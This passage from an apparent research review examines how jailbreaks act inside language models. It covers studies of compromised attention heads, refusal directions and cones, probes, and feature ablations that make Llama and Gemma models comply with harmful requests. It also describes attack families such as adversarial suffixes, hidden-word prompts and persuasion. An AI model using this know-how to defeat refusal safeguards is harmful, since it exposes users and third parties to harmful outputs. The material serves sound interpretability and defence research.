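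Such a result for real wrappers wouldn't contradict the findings on GCG suffixes, because a search tuned those suffixes against the model and nobody tunes handwritten wrappers that way. Hu and colleagues found that attention on the request fell as an attack developed, but they compared versions of the same attack. They didn't compare finished attacks that succeed with finished attacks that fail.

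The wording of a prompt may not be a reliable guide to whether it will succeed either. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly altered prompts and found no pattern that distinguished the successful versions. For text, however, they relied on models' descriptions of lists of successes and failures.

Training experiments show more directly how attention and internal content are linked. Consistency training teaches a model to process a wrapped prompt as it would process the same prompt without the wrapper. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared four versions, which match the model's attention weights, its MLP activations, its residual stream or its written reply. The version for attention minimises

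$$\frac{1}{|S|\,H\,n}\sum_{\ell \in S}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{JSD}\big(A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,\text{clean}} \,\|\, A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,\text{wrapped}}\big).$$

Here $A_t^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention distribution of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ from token $t$. The sums run over the layers in $S$, the $H$ heads and the $n$ tokens that the two prompts share. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are identical, so the training pushes the model to attend as if the wrapper were absent.

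Matching attention reduced jailbreaks the most on average across five models, though its lead over matching the residual stream was within the margin of error. If the change in attention were only a side effect of a jailbreak, training attention back to normal probably would not help this much.

Gautam and colleagues then examined what training had changed. Training with any one of the three methods that match something internal also lowered the training losses of the other two, and all three moved the model's activations in similar directions. Blocking the resulting shift in the residual stream at any middle layer removed nearly all of the effect. Even the method that trains only where the model attends therefore works by changing what the residual stream contains.

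This was partly inevitable, because attention weights can affect the reply only through what they add to the stream. The concentration of the change is more informative. Copying a single mid-layer activation from a trained model into the original recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy on prompts where only the trained model had answered correctly. This analysis used Gemma-3-4B and multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, so it may not carry over to jailbreaks. The attention and MLP methods also adjusted the same attention matrices during training, which could account for some of the similarity, although a model with ordinary fine-tuning did not show the same pattern.

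### From the attack's words to particular attention heads

An explanation that combines tokens and features needs to identify the components that connect the attack's tokens to the refusal signal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) looked for these components among the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The study applied GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking, PAIR and other methods to harmful requests, and kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attack samples yielded 378 such pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. The results therefore describe only the rare attacks that succeeded on two fairly resistant models.

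They began with a mid-layer refusal direction, computed in the usual way, and traced it back to earlier heads. The method relies on a simple property of matrices:

$$\langle Wx,\, r\rangle = \langle x,\, W^\top r\rangle .$$

If a head multiplies its input by $W$, the dot product of its output with the refusal direction $r$ equals the dot product of its input with $W^\top r$. A researcher can repeat this step backwards through the layers to find, for each head, the direction $r_v$ in its output that contributes to the later refusal signal. The head's score on a prompt is the dot product of $r_v$ with the head's output at the end of the instruction.

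Yin and colleagues then compared how each head's scores were distributed over harmless instructions, refused harmful requests and successful attacks. They measured the overlap between two distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$ as

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx,$$

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share nothing. A head counted as relevant to harm if its scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. Most such heads behaved much the same under attack. The others split into "adversarially compromised heads", whose scores fell under attack, and "safety-aligned heads", whose scores rose.

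| Model | Heads analysed | Relevant, stable under attack | Compromised | Safety-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |

More than 60% of the compromised heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the safety-aligned heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend heavily on the cutoffs. Lowering them from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves Llama-3 with only seven compromised heads, while raising them to 0.6 gives it 45. The two types are probably better understood as the ends of a continuum than as separate kinds of head.

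Yin and colleagues tested whether the compromised heads matter by subtracting $0.8\,r_v$ from the output of each chosen head on the plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused. With eight heads changed, Llama-3 complied with 95.0% of the requests and Llama-2 with 81.6%. Changing all the compromised heads raised these rates to 99.5% and 83.7%. Changing the same number of random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%.

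A small change in the early layers is therefore enough to produce compliance without any attack tokens. Yin and colleagues call this a sufficient pathway, since real attacks may use others. The intervention also adds a push against refusal, which goes beyond switching the heads off. A stricter control would take random heads from the same early layers and push each by the same distance. The published procedure does not scale the vectors $r_v$ to a common length, so some heads may have received much larger pushes than others.

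The backward tracing is also incomplete. It follows only routes that pass through the attention heads of every layer in between, so it omits the MLPs and the direct route, in which a head's output stays in the residual stream until the middle layers. The scores are therefore rough estimates of each early head's influence, and the main evidence that these heads affect refusal comes from the intervention.

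### Which tokens lower the heads' scores

The same study traces the heads' scores back to the words of the prompt, which makes it especially relevant here. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the contribution of token $k$ is

$$z_k = A_k \cdot \frac{\langle v_k,\, r_v\rangle - \mu}{\sigma},$$

with $A_k$ the attention weight from the end of the instruction to the token, $v_k$ what the head reads from the token, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the projection on harmless prompts. The weights add up to 1, so the contributions add up to the head's standardised score.

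Yin and colleagues summed the contributions of the original request's tokens and the attack's tokens separately. The request's tokens contributed little in either type of head, with medians within ±0.15. The attack's tokens had a median contribution of about −1.5 in the compromised heads and about +1.5 in the safety-aligned heads, so the same words lowered one part of the refusal signal and raised another. A single "suspicion score" per word could not describe both effects, because the sign of a word's contribution depends on the head.

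The signs are less surprising than they look, because the researchers selected the compromised heads for totals that fell under attack and the safety-aligned heads for totals that rose. If the request contributes almost nothing, the attack's tokens must account for most of the difference. The attribution also shows that the change appears at the attack's tokens, though it could have appeared at the request's.

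It also leaves open whether the attack's tokens counteract refusal or only draw attention away from the request. Suppose a head's projection has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on harmless prompts. The request has a content of 4, so on its own it would give the head a score of 3. Now add an attack that takes 90% of the attention and has no relevant content. The request contributes 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3, and the attack's tokens contribute 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −0.9. Their contribution is negative only because their content is below the harmless mean, not because they counteract refusal. Reporting the attention weights and the content separately would show which explanation applies to the real heads.

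Some of the compromised heads are in the first layer, where the vector at each token contains only that token's embedding, with no context added yet. For these heads, a token-level description is about as complete as it can be. In later layers, the vector at the same token also contains information that earlier layers have gathered from the preceding text, so the token alone describes much less of what the head reads.

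### What remains in the middle layers

Lowering the activity of a few early heads doesn't remove every internal sign that a request is harmful. Yin and colleagues measured the average absolute activation along the traced refusal directions in the middle layers, then suppressed the safety-aligned heads to test whether those heads were sustaining that activation.

| Model | Plain harmful request | Successful attack | Attack, safety-aligned heads suppressed |
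|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |

They call what survives "robust harmful features" and conclude that attacks bypass the model's recognition of harm without erasing it. They also build a detector that reads these remaining signals before the model replies. The figures support a moderate version of the claim. The attacks lowered the average by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3, and suppressing the safety-aligned heads removed only another 18% and 14%. The average also uses absolute values, so it counts a strong push against refusal the same as a strong push towards it. Some of the heads were strongly negative under attack, so part of what remains may not be a warning of harm.

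Still, the result is a problem for any explanation that refers only to tokens. The attack's words strengthened some signals of harm, yet the model complied. To explain why, a researcher has to know which signals the later layers use to produce a refusal.

### The important tokens change from layer to layer

Kumar and Ahuja studied the same question by recording where LOCA, their search for the smallest set of changes that restores refusal, placed its patches. They tested an early, an early-middle and a middle layer in each model (3, 7 and 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 5, 10 and 15 in Gemma-2-2B). In the early layers, LOCA mostly patched tokens in the user's message. In the early-middle layers, its patches did not strongly favor either message tokens or chat-template tokens. By layer 15, it tended to patch chat-template tokens, though it still patched some tokens in the message.

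The user's message here includes both the attack's text and the harmful request, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters in the early layers. The preference for the message in those layers is also partly due to its length, since a long jailbreak has hundreds of tokens and the template only a few. Even a random choice would usually land in the message. In the "Developer Mode" example, two of the five patches at layer 3 were already on template tokens. The later shift to template tokens is harder to attribute to chance, because LOCA selected a handful of positions over hundreds of others.

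Kumar and Ahuja also divided the tokens into words and punctuation. LOCA favored neither in the early layers, but selected punctuation almost exclusively in the middle layers. However, Kumar and Ahuja classified every template token as punctuation, so the shift to the template would produce much of this result by itself. It doesn't show that commas and full stops in the user's message become nearly as important as the template. Some punctuation in the message probably carries information, since one of the two patches that restored refusal at layer 11 in the "Developer Mode" example was on a punctuation mark in the prompt.

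This and the work on attention heads suggest that the words of the attack and the request matter first, and that their effects then reach the reply through the template positions, as in the suffix experiments.

Which tokens are important therefore depends on the layer. At layer 3, they may include words that a user could recognise and delete. At layer 15, they are mostly template tokens, which are the same in every prompt, so an explanation has to describe the activations at those positions, whether as features, a direction or something else.

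### Starting from one harmful word

Tokens can also help researchers find features. In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could use a single token to find the features behind a harmful reply. They used Gemma-2-2B and 265 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and replies labeled for 14 kinds of harm.

For each prompt, another language model picked out the negative words and phrases in a harmful reply. A separate tool turned these into directions at layer 20. The researchers then compared the directions with the model's vector at every prompt token, and chose the token with the best match:

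$$t^* = \arg\max_{t}\, \max_{s}\, \cos\big(h_t^{(20)},\, s\big).$$

Here $h_t^{(20)}$ is the vector at token $t$ and $s$ is one of the directions. In each layer, they took the two SAE features most active at $t^*$, found other features with similar activation patterns, and amplified up to three features from the resulting group while the model wrote its reply. For comparison, they built groups from all tokens that matched at least one direction.

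Groups of features found using one token raised the harmfulness of replies about as effectively as those found by the better of two methods that used all the matching tokens. Das and colleagues conclude that a single harmful token is enough to locate the relevant features. The result suggests that the information is not spread evenly over the prompt. But "a single token" here means a single position in the text. By layer 20, repeated attention steps can have added information from earlier words to the vector at that position, so it may represent most of a sentence.

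The study also provides less evidence about jailbreaks than its title suggests. Its prompts were harmful requests with no jailbreak wrapper described, so the chosen token belonged to the request and not to an attack. That token could identify what made a request harmful, but not what made a jailbreak succeed. The method can look for the token only after the model gives a harmful reply, so it can't explain in advance why a prompt might work.

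Across all methods, amplifying features raised the harmfulness score in 17.4% of 10,306 runs. Amplifying the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts raised the score in 6.0% of runs. The features' effect therefore depended on the words in the prompt, which also counts against explaining success by features alone. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a harmless question leaves little room for a harmful answer.

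A third condition that amplified random features by the same amount would help separate the effect of these particular features from the effect of disturbing the model. This matters because some feature names have no evident link to harm. At layer 23, for example, amplifying a group of features labelled as weather forecasts, graphics programming and mathematical symbols was especially effective on prompts about financial crime and theft. In the larger chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT, amplification had only limited effects.

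### Following whole paths

The evidence so far has come from single stages, such as a token, a head or a group of features. An attribution graph is meant to connect these stages. Its nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its links show the estimated influence of each feature on later ones. In principle, such a graph could run from the prompt's tokens to the first word of the reply, combining tokens and features in one explanation.

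In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat. Each pair had a harmless prompt, such as a question about cooking, and a jailbreak attempt. They trained a 4,096-feature transcoder for each layer and estimated each link as the gradient between two features times the earlier feature's activation.

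They then counted how many features had become weaker or newly active under attack, and measured "path rerouting". The weight of a path is the product of its link weights. For a path $p$ in the graph of the harmless prompt $x$, the change under the attack $\tilde x$ is

$$R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\tilde x) - A(p;x)|}{A(p;x) + \epsilon},$$

where $A$ is the path's weight and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If three links have weights of 2, 0.5 and 1, the path's weight is 1. An attack that reduces the middle link to 0.2 lowers it to 0.4, so $R$ is 0.6. The measure averages this over the 20 strongest paths.

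Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting correlated with success (r = 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72), but the number of weakened features (r = −0.13) and the number of new features (r = 0.16) did not. Wagle and colleagues infer that successful jailbreaks route computation around the model's safety mechanisms instead of switching them off.

The choice of prompts makes this inference hard to accept. A feature counts as suppressed if it is active on the harmless prompt and much weaker under attack. But features that support refusal should be mostly inactive on a question about cooking, so the measure can't detect whether a jailbreak has suppressed them. Yeo and colleagues used plain harmful requests for the comparison instead, and found that successful jailbreaks suppressed such features.

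Rerouting has a related problem, because a change of subject would alter the paths through the model whether or not it produced a jailbreak. The two successes described in detail both start from a harmless subject and move through a linking idea to a harmful one. Their rerouting scores were 1.49 and 1.14, against an average of 0.64 for all the pairs. The failed attack chosen for comparison scored 0.46, but it only told the model to ignore its training and comply with everything, and contained no specific harmful request that the model could have fulfilled. Pairs that kept the request constant would show whether rerouting is related to compliance.

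Wagle and colleagues also tried to undo the four successful attacks by zeroing the three features that had emerged most strongly, but the model still didn't refuse any of the attacks. They take this as a sign that the attacks' effects are spread over many features, which is possible. But LOCA often restored refusal in a newer Llama model with only a few changes. Some of those changes strengthened features that the jailbreak had weakened, which zeroing newly emerged features can't do.

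The features in these graphs also cover only part of the computation. With the transcoders' reconstruction error included, the model's predictions were almost identical to the original's (a mean KL divergence of 0.0014). Without it, the divergence was 47, so the features lacked most of what the model needed to make sensible predictions. The graphs also leave the tokens and attention heads to the error term instead of representing them separately. So they can't show which words in an attack rerouted a path, and an account that combines tokens and features would need that link.

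### When the harmful word isn't in the prompt

Suppose a hidden-word prompt gives several harmless words, asks the model to join their first letters, and then requests instructions for making whatever they spell. No word in the prompt names anything dangerous, so the model has to work out the dangerous word itself. If it does and begins to answer, it is unclear what a list of the prompt's tokens could explain about why the jailbreak succeeded.

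A token-level explanation could identify the words that supply the letters. Deleting any one of them would probably stop the model from giving a harmful answer, so all of them would appear necessary in an ablation test. But the deletion would also change what the user was asking for, so the test wouldn't explain why the attack succeeds. A researcher can remove an adversarial suffix and leave the request in place, but here the same words form both the attack and the request.

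Most of the token-level measures, including the attention rate, would have nothing to measure, because no part of the text states the harmful request. Das and colleagues' method searches for a prompt token that matches a harmful concept, and they note that some prompts may have no such token.

At least two explanations would fit the same tokens. The model might assemble the word internally before it replies but fail to connect it with the features that normally lead to refusal. Further training on disguised requests might fix this. Or the model might process the letters separately and put the word together only as it writes. It would then have no representation of the dangerous object when it began its reply, so the features that detect harm would have nothing to respond to. In that case, checking again after the first few words of the reply might work better than further training.

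A researcher could tell them apart by checking whether the feature that represents the object is active at the last template token, before the reply begins, or only after the model has written the word. If the feature is already active at the template token, adding the missing harm signal there should produce a refusal that fits the hidden subject. If it becomes active only in the reply, the written word is a token that the model can read, and whether the model stops or continues depends on which features that word activates.

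## Whether jailbreaks share one internal mechanism

If most jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, findings from some attacks should carry over to others. Ball and colleagues found this in steering experiments, where a vector from one type of attack stopped attacks of other types. But researchers who tried to predict which attacks would succeed found that the attacks had much less in common.

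### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, which may include the 300 plain requests, since 35 × 300 is only 10,500. They ran the prompts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and an automated grader judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. The median method succeeded 2% to 26% of the time, depending on the model, while the best method reached 14% on Llama-3.2-3B and over 90% on Ministral-8B.

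Kirch and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the activations at the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers. They compared a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, with two non-linear probes: an MLP with eight hidden units and a small transformer. Half of the examples were successful attacks, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

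On new prompts from jailbreak methods they had been trained on, the probes were more than 80% accurate for both Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In a harder test, probes were trained on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested on the tenth. Their mean accuracy was usually below 70%, many did worse than random guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%. Probes did consistently better on Ministral, which has no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit largely distinct features.

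However, a probe could produce these results without detecting any mechanism. If attack A works on 80 of 100 requests and attack B on 20 of 100, a probe that only recognises each attack's style can predict success for every A and failure for every B, and be right 80% of the time. If it is then tested on attack C, which is worded like B but works on 80 of 100 requests, it will predict failure every time and score 20%, far below chance. Success rates do differ this much between methods, so style is a useful cue. Training a classifier on only the name of the attack would show how much of the accuracy comes from style.

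There is good evidence that probes take such shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, without jailbreaks. The probes were at least 98% accurate on requests from the datasets they were trained on, but they recognised at most 43% of the harmful requests in two other datasets, and sometimes almost none. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classed most of these harmless requests as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

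Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against the models having a stable representation of harm. But a probe needs only one cue that separates its training examples. If phrasing and harm both separate them, the probe may rely on phrasing even though the model represents harm well. Similarly, the poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues found is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because it measures how their probes perform. They accept that there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

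They also tested whether the probes had found anything that affects behaviour. Using 100 plain harmful requests, they changed the activations in a middle layer until the probe would predict success or failure. They did this for the linear probe by adding or subtracting a multiple of its weights, and for the others by taking repeated small steps along the gradient. Pushing towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Pushing towards failure reduced that rate, and with the MLP probe the reduction was larger than from a short round of safety training on the same data. The MLP probe had larger effects than the linear one in both directions, at settings that left MMLU scores close to normal.

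The probes had therefore learned more than irrelevant style. But these requests contained no jailbreak, so the experiment doesn't show that attacks use the same features. If anything, it slightly favours a shared mechanism, since a probe trained on many attacks could control the answers to requests that contained none of them. A more informative test would be to train a probe without examples of one attack, then try to stop that attack with it.

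That is roughly what Ball and colleagues did with their vectors, and the two sets of results may be compatible. Their vectors capture how an attack changes a request on average, whereas the probes were trained to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. All attacks might push a request in a similar direction, while those that fail do so for different reasons.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that a jailbreak that works on one model is more likely to work on another if the two models represent prompts similarly. This suggests that jailbreaks exploit something more general than the quirks of one model. But the result is about the same prompt on different models, so different jailbreaks on one model could still work through different mechanisms.

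### Whether the model still represents the harm

Some jailbreaks might make the model represent a harmful request as harmless, while others might leave the representation of harm intact but stop it from causing a refusal. An often-repeated figure suggests that the second mechanism is the norm. Kumar and Ahuja, for example, write that the model accurately represents the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, citing *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023).

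In the original experiment, Zou and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a direction in Vicuna-13B that separated the two groups with over 90% accuracy on new instructions. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they applied a handwritten jailbreak and an adversarial suffix. This figure covers harmful and harmless instructions together, whether or not the jailbreak worked.

The share of successful jailbreaks that the model represented as harmful could be much lower than the overall accuracy. Suppose the test had 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions, and 90% accuracy meant 20 errors. The handwritten jailbreak worked about half the time, so it would have succeeded on about 50 of the harmful instructions. If all 20 errors were among those 50, the model would have represented only 30 of them, or 60%, as harmful. The true share may well be higher, but the published accuracy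 doesn't establish that it is 90%. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different datasets, so phrasing may have helped to separate them. Still, the experiment gave early evidence that a jailbreak can succeed even when the model represents the instruction as harmful.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) first removed the chat-template tokens that follow the user's instruction in prompts to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Llama-3 then refused 59% of harmful instructions, down from 96%, and the other two models also refused less often. The model has read the whole request by the end of the instruction, so something that matters for refusal must happen at the template tokens.

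Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last template token. At each position they computed one mean for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked which mean was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions it answered and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, these activations were closer to the mean for instructions that were also harmful or also harmless. At the last template token, they were closer to the mean for instructions that got the same response. Activations thus mainly reflect harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second.

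For the first position, this gives a harmfulness score, averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{inst}},\, \mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{inst}},\, \mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $h_{\text{inst}}$ is the activation at the last token of the instruction and each $\mu$ is the mean of one group. A positive score means the activation is closer to the harmful group. They built a refusal score the same way, using the activation at the last template token.

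Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction from each position to test whether the two signals have different effects. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless instructions. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction caused up to 94% refusals and the refusal direction up to 100%, though the harmfulness direction was much weaker on the other two models. Since refusals alone couldn't distinguish the directions, they added a question to each instruction asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. A direction that represents harm should now make the model answer "Certainly", while one that represents refusal should make it answer "No".

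Steering harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful instructions, steering away from harmfulness produced "No", but steering away from refusal did not.

This is strong evidence that the directions differ, but it's less clear what the refusal direction contains. If it carries some information about harm and also makes words like "No" more likely, steering along it would push the answer both ways, and the second effect could hide the first. The same could happen in reverse with harmful instructions. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports an even cleaner separation, in which changing the recognition of harm doesn't cause refusal at all. That doesn't match the 94% on Llama-3, so the two studies may have isolated somewhat different directions.

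### Which attacks hide the harm

Zhao and colleagues applied their scores to adversarial suffixes, handwritten templates and persuasion, in which requests are rewritten to include arguments that they are legitimate. They also classified a prompt as harmful whenever its harmfulness score was positive, so the accuracy on successful jailbreaks is the share that the model still represented as harmful.

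| Model | Suffixes | Templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Suffixes hardly ever hid the harm, even though the harm score comes from the end of the suffix, where they could have changed it. They lowered the refusal score instead, and so did templates. Persuasion hid the harm in 58% of its successes on Llama-2 but only 25% on Qwen2, while templates hid it in almost half of their successes on Qwen2 but never on the Llama models. How a jailbreak works therefore depends on both the attack and the model, and the same attack can work either way on the same model.

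The steering results and the score's accuracy on harmless questions suggest that it mostly reflects harm, at least in these three models. It correctly classified between 79% and 100% of the harmless questions that the models had wrongly refused because of alarming words, such as how to kill the lights in a room. The probes that Wang and colleagues studied, which measured phrasing, misclassified 40% to 80% of similar questions as harmful. Phrasing could still affect the score, which might explain why persuasion, which changes the phrasing the most, scores low.

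### More than one refusal direction

The refusal signal may have several parts too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of subtracting averages. They wanted each direction to control refusal both when added and when ablated, with little effect on other answers. They then extended the search from single directions to whole cones:

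$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

The $b_i$ are perpendicular directions, and the cone contains every combination of them with nonnegative coefficients. If $N$ is 1, the cone is the familiar single direction. If $N$ is 2, it is a quarter of a plane, and every direction in it should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The least effective directions in a cone became even less effective as the number of dimensions increased, especially in smaller models.

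A cone alone doesn't show that there are several mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still influence each other. Later layers may turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this when they ablated a direction perpendicular to the ordinary refusal direction. They therefore used a stricter definition, under which two directions are independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged in every layer.

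Several directions came close to meeting this criterion. Ablating any of them jailbroke the models more often than ablating a random vector did, though each new direction tended to be weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of them together produced more harmful answers, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the ordinary refusal direction. Combining ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions contribute different things to refusal.

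It's less clear that jailbreaks use this variety, because a gradient search can find directions that ordinary prompts never affect. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that an adversarial suffix could suppress one of the independent directions, and such suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But they had optimised the suffixes to suppress that direction, so the result doesn't show that role-play or persuasion also suppresses it. They also optimised all the directions for the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

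Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction can be enough to control refusal still stands, but the cones contradict the further claim that refusal has only one such direction. They also weaken the evidence that all attacks make the same change. Suppose, as an invented example, that plain harmful requests average (4, 4) along two independent refusal directions, harmless ones average (0, 0), and the model refuses if the two numbers add up to more than 6. One attack moves a harmful request to (1, 4) and another moves it to (4, 1). The model complies in both cases because the total falls to 5, although each attack lowers a different number.

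The difference between the averages points diagonally, and both attacks reduce the projection onto it from 5.7 to 3.5. Restoring that projection adds 1.5 to each number, which gives (2.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 2.5), and the model refuses again. A researcher who measured only this direction would see the same fall under both attacks and could stop both with the same edit, even though each attack had lowered a different number. Yu and colleagues stopped four kinds of attack with one edit, and that result is likewise compatible with several mechanisms.

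### Different routes into a shared late stage

Much of this evidence fits together if attacks start by affecting the model in different ways but share a late stage. A persuasive rewrite may weaken the signs of harm, while a suffix may leave them in place but keep them from producing a refusal signal at the template tokens. In both cases the refusal signal is weak just before the reply, which would explain why probes detect differences between attacks that respond to the same steering.

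*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes a similar pathway from recognising harm to writing a refusal. Some jailbreaks weaken both stages, while others leave recognition stronger and mainly weaken the refusal stage. Information about harm is already readable in base models, and safety training mostly strengthens the later stage. This two-stage pathway would explain why some attention heads keep signalling harm under attack, as Yin and colleagues found.

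The late stage also seems to be more uniform than what comes before it. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* looked at SAE features at the token just before the reply and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, plus specialised features that affect the style of the refusal. Ablating a direction computed from unsafe requests removed most safety refusals, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities, so that direction alone does not control every kind of refusal.

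Calling the late stage shared risks being circular. All successful jailbreaks end in compliance, so their activations should look more alike the closer to the reply researchers measure, whatever the attacks did earlier. Zhao and colleagues make this point about earlier studies, in which jailbreaks resembled harmless requests at the last template token. The similarity may mean only that the model was about to answer both.

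The openings of replies also vary under attack. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared each model's likely openings with and without an attack, in cases where the most likely opening under attack had a high risk of leading to a harmful answer. In Gemma 4, 76% of these openings weren't among the 100 most likely ones for the plain request. In Qwen 3.8, 57% were among those 100 but became risky only in the context of the attack. In Gemma 3, 19% were among the 100 and already risky without the attack. These comparisons cover only outputs, so a weaker refusal signal could still be the cause of all three patterns. But the differences rule out a shared final state, so the claim that jailbreaks share a late stage has to be limited to the loss of the refusal signal.

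To avoid the circularity, a researcher would have to define that signal before looking at any jailbreak, using only plain requests and including all the independent directions. The researcher would then restore the signal at the template tokens during many kinds of successful attacks, changing nothing else. If attacks from one family still succeeded with the signal back at its normal level, or had never lowered it, the shared-stage reading would be wrong for that family. The researcher would also need to apply the same edit to harmless requests in the same wrappers. If the model refused those too, the test would show only that the edit can force a refusal.

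Prefill attacks look like an exception, since the attacker writes the start of the reply and can bypass the template tokens. For attacks that work through the prompt alone, Kirch and colleagues' dataset would suit the test well because it combines the same 300 requests with every method.

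## Whether the features named are necessary, sufficient and readable

An ablation test can miss an important feature if another feature compensates for its removal. Researchers call this the hydra effect. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (AAAI 2026) reports signs of it in refusal.

### Features that stay silent until others are gone

The researchers gave 861 harmful requests to Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refused more than 90% of them. For each request, they first listed the SAE features in each layer that pointed most nearly along the refusal direction, and lengthened the list until ablating all of it produced a harmful answer. They then pruned the list by putting back random blocks of five features and measuring how much this changed the probability that the reply would start with "I". For the first block, the measure is

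$$\Delta(V) = \frac{|P(C) - P(C \setminus V)|}{P(C)},$$

where $C$ is the whole list, $V$ is the block, and $P(A)$ is the probability of "I" after ablating the set $A$. Blocks with little effect left the list. In a third stage, the researchers trained a factorization machine, a predictor that weighs pairs of features as well as single ones, and used it to find more features related to those on the pruned lists.

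The pruning step tests each block while much of the list is still ablated, so it can detect a feature that matters only when others are missing. About two thirds of the features it kept were inactive on the requests. The researchers then repeated the ablation but excluded these inactive features.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct features on the pruned lists | 2,538 | 110 |
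| Inactive on the requests | 1,656 | 77 |
| Harmful answers after ablating the full lists | 33% | 70% |
| Harmful answers after ablating only the active features | 12% | 43% |

Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing unless the feature would later become active. The researchers conclude that removing the active features switches on inactive ones, which then keep the model refusing.

An invented example shows how such a backup affects an ablation test. Suppose a model refuses when the activations of features A and B add up to more than 4. A's activation is 6 on a harmful request. B is a backup whose activation is 5 minus A's, or zero if that is negative.

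| Ablated | A | B | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 6 | refusal |
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | refusal |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | refusal |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | compliance |

Ablating one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though A normally produces the behavior on its own. Comparing a successful jailbreak with the refused request could also miss B, because B may be inactive in both.

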